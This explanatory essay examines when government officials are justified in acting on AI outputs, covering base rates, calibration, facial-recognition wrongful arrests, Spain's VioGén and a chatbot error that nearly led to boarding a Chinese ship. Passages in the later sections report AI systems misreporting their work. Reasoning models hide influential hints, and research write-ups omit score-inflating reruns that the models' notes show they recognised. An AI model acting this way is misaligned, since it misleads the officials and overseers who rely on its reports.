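# Epistemic and ethical constraints on acting on AI outputs in high-stakes government decisions

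## AI outputs and high-stakes government decisions

Government officials use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help them decide whom to investigate, detain, pay, admit to the country or attack. An AI output is the number, name, list, prediction or text that such a system gives an official to use. An official is anyone who exercises public power or prepares for its exercise, including caseworkers, intelligence analysts and ministers. Deciding when an official is justified in acting on an output raises questions of both knowledge and ethics. Wrong outputs can have serious consequences. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a CNN account in The Straits Times, reports that the US military came close to boarding a Chinese ship in 2026 after an analyst's chatbot misidentified the cargo.

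Fifty-six US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, and deemed 445 of them "high-impact" (GovExec, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). About half, 1,818, had been deployed or piloted (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report, so the list omits the uses most likely to end in violence. The list also counts uses rather than decisions, so a single entry may be one office's experiment or a tool that handles millions of claims.

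### Five kinds of output

A score places one person or file on a scale. When courts decide whether to release a defendant before trial, they use scores for the estimated risk that the defendant will reoffend or fail to appear.

A match is a finding that two records belong to the same person or thing, such as a face in camera footage and a face in a police database. The FBI reported 50 uses of AI in 2025 and designated nine of them, including facial recognition, as high-impact, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

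US agencies can use AI to rank job applicants against a scoring scheme, as the Office of Personnel Management discusses in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). A rank only shows how an applicant compares with the others, so the top applicant may just be the best of a weak field.

A forecast is about something that has not happened yet, such as the number of burglaries in a district next week. A police force may use it to decide where to send patrols, but nobody can check it against the facts when the police act on it. By contrast, a detective who gets a match from an identification system can look for other evidence of who the person is.

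Generated text covers summaries, drafts and answers to questions. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports that the British government's in-house chatbot, Redbox, had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025, before officials began to wind it down in favour of commercial products. Text is the hardest kind of AI output to trace. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends one to two hours a day structuring his thoughts with a chatbot. But his ministry, answering AlgorithmWatch's freedom of information request, stated that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

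These kinds of output overlap. A bail score is also a forecast about one person, and a hiring tool may rank applicants and write a rationale for each. The kind of output also doesn't show what kind of system produced it. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) sorts systems into five technical classes, from rules that programmers write by hand to "agentic" systems. A score can come from hand-written rules or from a model that even experts cannot follow, and it may look the same on the official's screen.

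### Where an output enters a decision

A benefits office deciding whether to stop a household's payments can use AI outputs at every stage. When it gathers facts, a matching system may link the recipient's name to a wage record, and a chatbot may condense a thick file into a page. When it assesses those facts, it may use a score or forecast to estimate how likely the household is to have hidden income or run up a debt. Placing the household near the top of an investigator's ranked list is in effect a recommendation, and a generated draft may include an explicit recommendation to suspend payments. The office may also automate the decision itself by setting the system to stop payments whenever the score passes a certain point.

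Scholars of public administration often classify AI systems by whether they suggest, offload or supersede a human judgement. Rystrøm and colleagues object that a "suggesting" system might produce a single risk score or paragraphs of text, which raise different governance problems. The objection is fair, so one has to know both the kind of output and its role in the decision.

An AI output's role in a decision may also differ in practice from its role on paper. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), applies its stricter rules where an output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects, and a use can qualify even if a human oversees it. To apply this to hiring, OPM looks at what actually justifies the decision. The justification comes from the official's own judgement if the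 official reads the applicant's documents and would reach the same result from them alone. If officials approve outputs without reading the record, the output is the principal basis, even when the procedure includes a review step. The same test works just as well for a benefits office or a targeting cell. An official's signature is weak evidence that the judgement was the official's own, especially since people tend to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias).

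European lawmakers have been somewhat more willing to treat the early stages as harmless. The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses but exempts some systems within the list, including those that only do preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, and the law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the European Commission wants it read narrowly. A narrow reading makes sense because an official who receives a mistaken recommendation may still have the facts to check it against, but if the mistake was made while gathering the facts, everyone later in the chain bases their judgement on it.

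### What makes a decision high-stakes

A high-stakes decision is one in which the state can impose severe harm on people who cannot walk away and have not consented to the risk, and the harm is irreversible or nearly so. A parking fine is coercive and nobody consents to it, but it is small and the city can refund it. A dangerous operation in a public hospital may do irreversible harm, but the patient has agreed to it. Jailing someone for a week because of a false match has all four features, since releasing them does not give back the week. If benefits are wrongly stopped, the office can pay the arrears, but the harm is much harder to reverse for a household that has lost its flat in the meantime.

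Government definitions each overlap with different parts of this one. OMB's definition covers significant effects on any of several protected interests, including civil liberties, access to housing and employment, and health and safety. It does not include reversibility, and the memo excludes AI in national security systems. The criteria in Article 7 of the EU AI Act are closer to the four features. Before adding a use to the high-risk list, the Commission must weigh how intense the harm could be, whether people can reasonably opt out, how unequal the power is, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. It may not treat an adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

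OMB presumes that AI used in federal hiring is high-impact. Under the four-part definition, however, most hiring decisions are borderline, because a rejected applicant loses something that matters but can usually apply elsewhere.

Sources differ on what officials should assume when the stakes are unclear. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a mandatory questionnaire, grades automated decisions into four levels and takes duration and reversibility into account. Its instructions direct departments that do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing the answer to any of the 65 questions about risk lowers the assessed stakes. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026), a philosophical paper on machine claims in public matters, defends the opposite default, arguing that prudence requires treating a domain as high-stakes while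 plausible harms to basic interests remain. This seems the better rule for irreversible harm. It usually requires only one more check, though in an emergency the delay can itself do harm.

### Two errors and a threshold

Suppose the benefits office has a tool that estimates the probability that each of ten households has hidden income. The estimates are 95, 90, 80, 70, 60, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. Five of the households, those at 95, 90, 70, 60 and 30 per cent, do have hidden income, but the office does not know this when it acts.

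A benefits agency has to pick a threshold, the probability above which it will act on the claim that a household has hidden income. Stopping payments to an honest household is a false positive, and leaving a household with hidden income alone is a false negative.

| Threshold | Households that lose payments | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 1 |
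| 85% | 2 | 0 | 3 |

With a threshold of 50 per cent, the office wrongly penalises the honest household scored at 80 per cent and misses the dishonest one scored at 30. Raising the threshold to 85 per cent protects every honest household but lets three dishonest ones keep receiving money. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so the office needs a better tool or more evidence to reduce both. The table does not show which row the office should choose, because that depends on how bad it is to leave an honest family without income compared with overpaying a dishonest one. The office could also use two thresholds, telephoning households above 25 per cent and stopping payments only above 85.

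### What an official may believe and what an official may do

Epistemic constraints limit how confident an official can justifiably be in a claim, given the AI output and everything else in the file. Ethical constraints limit what the official may do to people on the basis of that belief. Officials tend to confuse the two because, in most offices, a finding and its consequence appear on the same form. Two hypothetical cases show the difference.

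A benefits auditor gets a match from a well-tested tool, checks it against the employer's payroll and correctly concludes that a father of three owes the office £60. To make sure the office recovers the money, he stops all the family's payments that afternoon, without notice. His belief about the debt is very well supported, but stopping the payments this way is wrong, and a more accurate tool would not change that.

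In the other case, a forecasting tool gives a 10 per cent chance that a river will breach its bank overnight. The duty officer misreads the figure as near-certainty and sends volunteers to offer residents a lift to higher ground. The forecast doesn't justify her confidence, but the offer is still a decent one to make at 10 per cent, since it takes few resources and anyone may decline it. If she had sent police to clear the houses by force, her misreading would have mattered a great deal, because a forced evacuation is justified only by a much higher chance of a breach. The epistemic and ethical constraints are therefore distinct but connected, because how much an official needs to know depends on what the official means to do.

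One epistemic dispute is over how far an official should defer to an AI system that is more reliable than people. On one view, the system's output should replace the user's own reasons, because a caseworker who mixes personal judgement with the output of a more accurate tool will often make the result worse. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this view "AI Preemptionism" and rejects it. Lange argues that an output should count as one reason among the user's others, because AI systems are opaque, their authority tends to reinforce itself, and they lack the signs by which people notice that an expert has gone wrong. Suppose a tool puts the chance of hidden income at 90 per cent, but the caseworker has just received a letter from the employer showing that the wage record belongs to someone else of the same name. A strict preemptionist would have to set the letter aside unless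 the tool had been built to take account of it, and that would be a mistake. The example is less helpful in deciding how much weight to give a caseworker's general impression of a family against the same 90 per cent, and there the preemptionist's argument is stronger. Lange concedes that the weighing is demanding in practice.

### Four conditions for acting on an output

An official who acts on an AI output in a high-stakes case has four conditions to meet:

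1. The official reads the output correctly, and takes it for no more than it is.
2. The evidence, including the output, is strong enough for this particular action.
3. The action is not one that would be wrong whatever the odds.
4. The official knows enough about the tool to answer for relying on it.

A detective can violate any one of these constraints while meeting the others. Suppose a facial recognition system returns a man's photograph with a similarity score of 0.93. If she takes this to mean a 93 per cent chance that he is the robber, she has misread the score, which measures how alike two images are. If she reads it correctly but arrests him on that alone, she may have had enough evidence to look into his movements but not to arrest him. Further evidence might make his guilt all but certain, but no probability of guilt would make it permissible to detain his sister to force him to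 give himself up. Finally, she may do everything else right but not know whether anyone has tested the system on grainy night-time footage like hers, in which case she cannot explain to a court, or to him, why she trusted it. OMB touches on this by requiring agencies to train operators of high-impact AI to interpret and act on its output.

All four restrain the official who uses AI, but human judgement also errs, and an agency that refuses a better tool harms people too. Suppose social workers reading files unaided overlook 30 of every 100 children in serious danger, and the same workers with a tested tool overlook 20. Refusing the tool leaves ten more children in danger, and reports on the harms of AI will not count them. The comparison must also include false positives. If using the tool also leads to investigations of 200 more innocent families, the case for it is less clear.

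Regulators give some weight to the downsides of not using AI. OMB requires agencies to assess the potential impacts of "using or not using" a high-impact system, and the EU AI Act's criteria include the size and likelihood of a system's benefits. OPM opens its hiring memo by warning that agencies may be compromising efficiency and quality by failing to adopt AI.

The reply is strongest against the demand for evidence. Few agencies have ever measured how often their caseworkers' hunches prove right, and it would be odd to reject a tool with a known error rate in favour of a person with an unknown one. The reply is weaker against the other conditions. Even if a tool outperforms every caseworker, a similarity figure is still not a probability, and the auditor is still not justified in leaving a family without income for the sake of £60.

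## What a model's output does and does not tell an official

Officials often misread an AI output by treating it as the answer to a different question. For example, a screening tool's error rate measures how often it misclassifies honest and dishonest people. The official needs to know how likely it is that the person being screened is dishonest, which can be a very different figure.

### Flags and base rates

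Suppose a border agency screens 100,000 travellers, 100 of whom carry forged papers. Its tool catches 99 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 travellers with forged papers and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so about 9 per cent of the 1,098 people flagged have forged papers.

An officer who has heard that the tool is "99 per cent accurate" will probably treat a flag as close to certain, although only about 1 in 11 flagged people is a forger. The 99 per cent figure is the share of forgers whom the tool flags. Honest travellers outnumber forgers by 999 to 1, so the 1 per cent of them whom the tool wrongly flags far outnumber the forgers it catches.

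The result is very different if the base rate is 1 in 10, as it might be among travellers officers have already picked out for questioning.

| | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases among 100,000 people | 100 | 10,000 |
| Correct flags | 99 | 9,900 |
| Wrong flags | 999 | 900 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 9% | 92% |
| Real cases among people not flagged | 1 in 98,902 | 1 in 892 |

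Odds make the calculation quicker. The tool is 99 times as likely to flag a forger as an honest traveller, so a flag multiplies the odds that a traveller is a forger by 99. Odds of 1 to 999 become 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10. Odds of 1 to 9 become 99 to 9, or 11 to 1. The flag is equally strong evidence in both settings, but an officer who doesn't know the base rate can't work out how likely a flagged traveller is to be a forger.

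A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first. If the agency put the 1,098 flagged travellers through another tool with the same error rates, that tool would flag about 98 of the forgers and 10 of the honest people, and a double flag would be right about 91 per cent of the time. But if both tools use the same smudged scan, the second will repeat many of the first one's mistakes. An officer who examines the passport itself under an ultraviolet lamp is a better second check than another program. A flag that is right 9 per cent of the time is a good enough reason for that examination, though how much certainty an arrest would need is a separate question.

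### Scores, ranks and calibration

An official can read a score as a probability only if the tool is calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the claims it scores at 80 per cent prove true. The estimates for the ten households in the benefits example pass a rough check. The five highest add up to 3.95 expected cases of hidden income, and there were four. The five lowest add up to 1.05, and there was one. But ten households are far too few to show that the tool is calibrated. An agency would want hundreds of past cases at each score level, including some that nobody had flagged, because an office that investigates only high scores never finds out whether its low scores were right.

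If every estimate were halved, the households would stay in the same order, so an investigator with time for five visits would pick the same five. But the top estimate would fall to 47.5 per cent, and an office that acts only above 50 per cent would act on nobody. A tool can therefore rank cases well even if its numbers are wrong. It can also have correct numbers and be useless for choosing between cases. If 0.1 per cent of travellers carry forged papers, a tool that gave every traveller a 0.1 per cent chance of carrying them would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help border officials decide whom to stop.

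A rank gives an official even less information, since the household at the top of a list of weak cases may have only a 3 per cent chance of hidden income. To turn the rank into a probability, the office has to count how often the top household on earlier lists turned out to have hidden income.

Good calibration on average can hide bad calibration for some people. Suppose a model gives each of 200 households an 80 per cent chance of having hidden income, and 160 of them do. If 95 of the 100 employee households have it but only 65 of the 100 self-employed ones, a caseworker should put a self-employed claimant's chance at 65 per cent. Crowd forecasts show a similar problem. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally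 matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### When the population changes

If 1 in 10 travellers in a vendor's test carried forged documents, the vendor could truthfully report that nine in ten of the forgery tool's flags were correct. At an airport where 1 in 1,000 travellers carry them, nine in ten of the same tool's flags would be wrong.

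The error rates can change too. If worn scanners at the airport tripled the rate of wrong flags to 3 per cent, the tool would flag 2,997 honest travellers, and about 3 per cent of its flags would be correct. The same input can also mean different things for different groups. A gap in a wage record might be a fair sign of undeclared work among office staff, but among fruit pickers it usually means the season is over.

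Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the US standards institute NIST tested 189 facial recognition algorithms for *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019) and found that many had false positive rates that differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten to a hundred. Some algorithms had much smaller gaps, and the technology has changed since, so a police force needs figures for the version it uses, measured on people like those it searches for.

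A similar problem arises when language models move from benchmarks to office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on its index of benchmark results. One organisation's tasks are a narrow test, but a ministry that picks a model by its leaderboard rank has even less evidence of how well the model will do real work.

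### Face matches read as identifications

Facial recognition software turns each face into a template, a long list of numbers, and the similarity score measures only how close two templates are, according to *AI Facial Recognition Technology Under Scrutiny in Florida Lawsuit*. To find the probability that a match is correct, police would need to know how often the top candidate in comparable searches was the right person.

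Suppose a police force runs 100 grainy photographs through a facial recognition database that contains the offender in 60 of the cases. Software that always returns its nearest candidate will return one for all 100. If it finds the right person in 50 of the 60, the top candidate is right half the time, however high the similarity scores are. That is a very good lead and may revive cases that detectives had given up on, but if the force arrested every top candidate, it would arrest 50 innocent people.

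Robert Dillon's lawsuit against several Florida police agencies is about this mistake. In November 2023 a man allegedly tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. According to the complaint, as described in Reason's *ACLU sues after facial recognition falsely identifies Florida man* (2026), an officer photographed the security footage with a phone as it played on a screen. An investigator then ran the photos through a facial recognition system, even though the face was partly in shadow and at an angle. The system returned Dillon as a match, though he lived more than 300 miles away. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* describes the result as a 93 per cent similarity score, but the police report that Reason cites presented it as 93 per cent confidence that he was the suspect. Deputies arrested Dillon in August 2024,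 and prosecutors dropped the charge after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work.

Much of the other evidence pointed away from Dillon. The restaurant's manager knew the suspect as a regular customer, and licence-plate readers had no record of Dillon's vehicles in the town around that date. Police left both facts out of the warrant application, according to *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, a page by the ACLU of Florida, the civil liberties group that represents him. The plate records are weak evidence, since Dillon could have borrowed a car, but he lives five hours away and is unlikely to have been a regular customer. The suspect had also picked up an order placed in advance, and Dillon alleges in his lawsuit that police never asked the restaurant whose account was used.

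The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the system, told ABC News (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026) that results are "never 'matches'" and that officers must establish probable cause independently. Comparing the two faces by eye is not an independent check, since the software picked Dillon because he looked like the suspect. An officer who then notices the likeness has learned very little. Dillon recalled arguing for 20 minutes with an officer who insisted he was looking at Dillon's mugshot.

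Other forces seem to have made the same error. US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was looking after four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota treated a facial recognition result as probable cause without corroborating it, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail* (2026). In Kentucky, a man accused of cheque fraud proved that he had not been at the bank, and in November 2026 a federal judge allowed his suit against the detective to go ahead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports his claim that the department's own policy already treated such results only as leads.

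CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. An official can't judge the technology's reliability from that count without also knowing how many searches police ran and how many led to the right person. The Florida system alone served 263 local police departments in mid-2022.

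*Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes how federal agents enforcing immigration law in Minnesota used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that searches a face against several government databases. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, told 404 Media in 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officials regarded an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer could disregard a birth certificate.

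This reading treats two claims as one. The app links a face to a record, and the record gives an immigration status. If each step were right 95 per cent of the time, the conclusion would hold in only about 90 per cent of cases. A birth certificate is independent evidence about the person's status, so an officer who ignores it discards the best available check.

Cox (2026) reports in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE also plans to give an app that verifies immigration status to potentially more than a thousand agencies. According to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026), the plan covers over 1,200 local police departments in 32 states and a database of 250 million entries. With a database that large, a one-in-a-million chance of error in each comparison would produce about 250 false matches per search.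 Gurmu and colleagues argue that these tools harm some racial groups more than others, and gaps like those NIST measured would have that effect even if agents scanned everyone at the same rate.

### "Low risk" in Spain's VioGén system

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. An officer answers questions about the case, and the system assigns a level of risk that guides how much protection the woman gets. *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe* (Satariano and Toll Pifarré, New York Times, 2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whom the system placed at low risk in January 2022. She went home without further protection, and seven weeks later her husband killed her.

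The headline repeats the police's mistake of treating "low risk" as "safe". Interior ministry figures in the article show that about 14 per cent of women rated low risk reported further harm, as did 8 per cent of those rated "negligible" risk. The 14 per cent figure is low only compared with the rates at higher risk levels. An officer who saw "about one in seven women at this level are harmed again" on the screen would find it harder to send someone home without help.

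A judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed found that 55 of them, or 56 per cent, had been rated at low or negligible risk. Most of the deaths came from these two levels because they held about 83 per cent of active cases. The other 17 per cent of cases accounted for 44 per cent of the deaths. By this rough comparison, which mixes figures from different periods, a woman at a higher level was nearly four times as likely to be killed. The difference in danger may well be larger, because women at higher levels also got more protection. VioGén therefore did rank women by danger to some extent.

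The system also estimates the risk of any further violence. Killings are far rarer than assaults and may have different warning signs, so an officer would still have to judge separately whether a woman's life was in danger, even if the estimate were perfectly calibrated.

### Why language models hallucinate

Generated text usually comes with no score. A language model produces it by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces such errors to two stages of training.

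In the first stage of training, a model learns patterns from a very large body of text. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model has little basis for predicting a birthday that appears in the text only once. The paper derives a lower limit on errors from this. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

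In the second stage, developers tune the model and compare it with others on tests that mostly give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Consider a model that knows 60 of 100 answers and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. It scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 40 questions, but about 64 if it guesses, with about 36 false answers. The paper proposes that tests should state a confidence target and set the penalty for wrong answers accordingly. With a target of 90 per cent, a wrong answer would lose nine points, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

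Figures that OpenAI published with the paper show how much this can matter. On a test of short factual questions, the company's older model o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined 52 per cent. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first, but the newer model is clearly better for an official who has to act on the answer, because it gives far fewer wrong ones.

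Specific details in a generated briefing, such as a case number, the date of a meeting or the name of a ship, therefore deserve the most suspicion. They also tend to make a briefing look well researched, and errors in them have found their way into official decisions.

### Stated confidence and stated reasons

An official can ask a model how sure it is, but the answer is more generated text. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) tested models' stated confidence on very hard academic questions. Most of the models got fewer than one in ten right, and the gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy was typically above 70 percentage points. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it includes only questions that leading models had failed, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. Forecasting tournaments, where the scoring punishes misplaced confidence,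 give a far better picture of what the best current systems can do. Stated confidence can therefore be useful, but only to the extent that it has proved reliable on similar questions, and for most government tasks no such record exists.

A model's account of its own reasoning is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. In the remaining cases, a caseworker reading the reasoning would have seen a plausible argument that left out the hint that had changed the answer.

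*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with the computation inside the model. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to do addition.

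If a generated draft recommends suspending someone's benefits because of inconsistent payslips, the explanation doesn't show that the payslips led to the recommendation. The office can test this by running the file again with consistent payslips, and then with a different name or postcode. If the recommendation stays the same with consistent payslips but changes with a different name or postcode, the draft gave the wrong reason for it.

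A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models each had 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a training method. The test compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's best method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after the evaluators adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

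The models' write-ups gave a more favourable picture. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, so chance variation made a useless method look better. If luck alone gives a run a one-in-ten chance of an impressive score, ten runs have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described their mechanisms in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so an official who verified them line by line could still be misled.

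The evaluators found much of this in the transcripts, where the working notes showed that the models recognised the reruns would inflate the scores. Written reasoning is therefore worth keeping and reading, even though it is often incomplete. An agency that receives only the finished report loses the best way to notice what the report omits.

### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies had to deal with vague and overconfident reports long before chatbots. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* reports that in the 1970s Samuel Wilson, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, wondered why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters do. Weather forecasters have a large advantage because they find out the next day whether it rained.

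The current American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015 and has since amended. The directive defines seven bands of likelihood, each with set wording. For instance, "likely" covers 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" covers 80 to 95. Confidence is a separate measure of how good the basis for the judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. An analyst must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

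Two people can give the same probability with different amounts of evidence. Someone who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads gives the next toss a 50 per cent chance of heads. Someone who has never seen the coin may give the same figure. A run of ten heads should barely change the first person's estimate, but it should make the second suspect that the coin is biased. An official who reads "70 per cent likely that the warehouse holds rockets" needs to know how much evidence the analyst has, because that shows how much another day of inquiry could change the estimate.

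The rule that likelihood and confidence go in separate sentences addresses a real problem. According to the National Intelligence University, senior readers had been confused by assessments that combined the two. The university also found differing sets of criteria for setting confidence levels. All of them gave the most weight to the quality of the sourcing, but only some included the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception.

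Translating AI outputs into the directive's terms is useful. If the base rate of forged papers is 1 in 1,000, a flag from the border tool means a 9 per cent chance that the papers are forged, which the directive calls "very unlikely". An analyst who mistook Dillon's similarity score of 93 for a probability would have written "very likely". The directive would not have helped in Dillon's case, because it exempts purely law enforcement information.

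Although the directive does not mention AI, it still requires an analyst who relies on a model's output to state a likelihood and explain its basis. The analyst cannot do that if the output is only a number.

| Output | For the likelihood | For the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Score | How often past cases with this score proved true | How many cases, how recent, and from which population |
| Match | How often the top candidate in similar searches was the right person | The quality of the image and the size of the database |
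| Rank | How often cases at this position proved real | Whether anyone also checked cases lower down the list |
| Forecast | A probability for a defined event by a set date | The system's scored record on similar questions |
| Generated text | A likelihood for each claim that the decision depends on | The original documents, which the analyst has read |

Few tools supply all of this today. Generated text falls furthest short, because the directive also requires products to separate underlying information from assumptions and judgements, and a chatbot's summary tends to blend them. A model can label its own summary "high confidence", but the directive requires the analyst's confidence in the evidence, which an analyst who has not seen the evidence cannot report.

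### Where AI forecasts hold up

AI outputs come closest to meeting these demands in forecasting, because the systems give probabilities for defined events and their forecasts are scored. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare AI systems with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. That is a statistical tie, because if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93 per cent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

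A result like this does not prove that bots and professionals forecast equally well. Metaculus made this point about its spring tournament, where the professionals led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, but the data were consistent with anything from a bot lead of 2.37 points to a professional lead of 4.87. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. However, very few ministries have forecasters this good on staff. The realistic alternative to a good bot is usually an official's own guess, and there is little reason to think that guess would be more accurate.

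The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. De Neufville had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks they are close, though he works with a company that builds forecasting bots.

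Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises a good objection to part of this evidence. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters can see the price on a prediction market, which is itself a fairly good forecast. None of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, human or AI, demonstrably beat the price they were given. A system can therefore do well on those questions by staying close to the market price, which an official can't do when there is no market for their question.

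The bots that tied with the professionals were also more elaborate than ordinary chatbots. According to its maker, the winner of the spring tournament runs several research processes in parallel, uses more than one model and combines the results of repeated runs. Metaculus also entered simpler bots that gave a single model a news summary and a standard prompt, and none of them reached the top ten. In the summer, a team made up of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. The tournament result may therefore not apply to the answer an official gets from an office chatbot.

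Many government questions resemble the ones in these tournaments. The spring set included questions about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Its questions covered economics, elections, health and geopolitics, and all were due to resolve within a few months. A finance ministry might ask a similar question about whether a neighbour's parliament will pass a budget by 1 March, and a migration agency might ask how many asylum claims to expect next quarter. These questions have public news coverage, comparable past cases and answers that will soon be known. An official who ignores a well-tested forecasting system on such questions is probably making worse plans than necessary.

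The resemblance is weaker for longer-range forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the tournament questions are all short-term, which limits what they can show. The company has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. A bot's record over three months is weak evidence of how well it can forecast for a 15-year defence plan. Forecasts of what would happen if a government imposed sanctions are even harder to score, because only one outcome, with or without sanctions, can be observed. In intelligence work, the decisive facts may be secret, and an adversary may have planted the information that is public.

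Questions about one person are the least like those the forecasting tournaments test. If a system predicts the number of asylum claims next quarter to within a few per cent, that is no evidence that it can predict whether a particular applicant will abscond, or identify whether the man in a blurred photograph has ever been to Jacksonville Beach.

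## How false and incomplete outputs become grounds for action

Officials often see an AI output only after other people have worked on it. An analyst summarises it, a supervisor approves the summary, and a commander or committee reads one paragraph of it in a longer document. To judge that paragraph, the last reader needs its provenance, the record of where its claims came from and what people and programs did to them. A false claim that loses its provenance can look like something the organisation has established. An organisation can also follow its procedures correctly and still do terrible harm if a fact in its files is out of date or missing.

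### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, revealed that the claim had come from a chatbot.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. With further help from AI, the analyst wrote up this conclusion in the format that intelligence reports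 normally follow.

The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of them, along with a third source, said planes were in the air, according to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report, found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had made a mistake, and called off the boarding.

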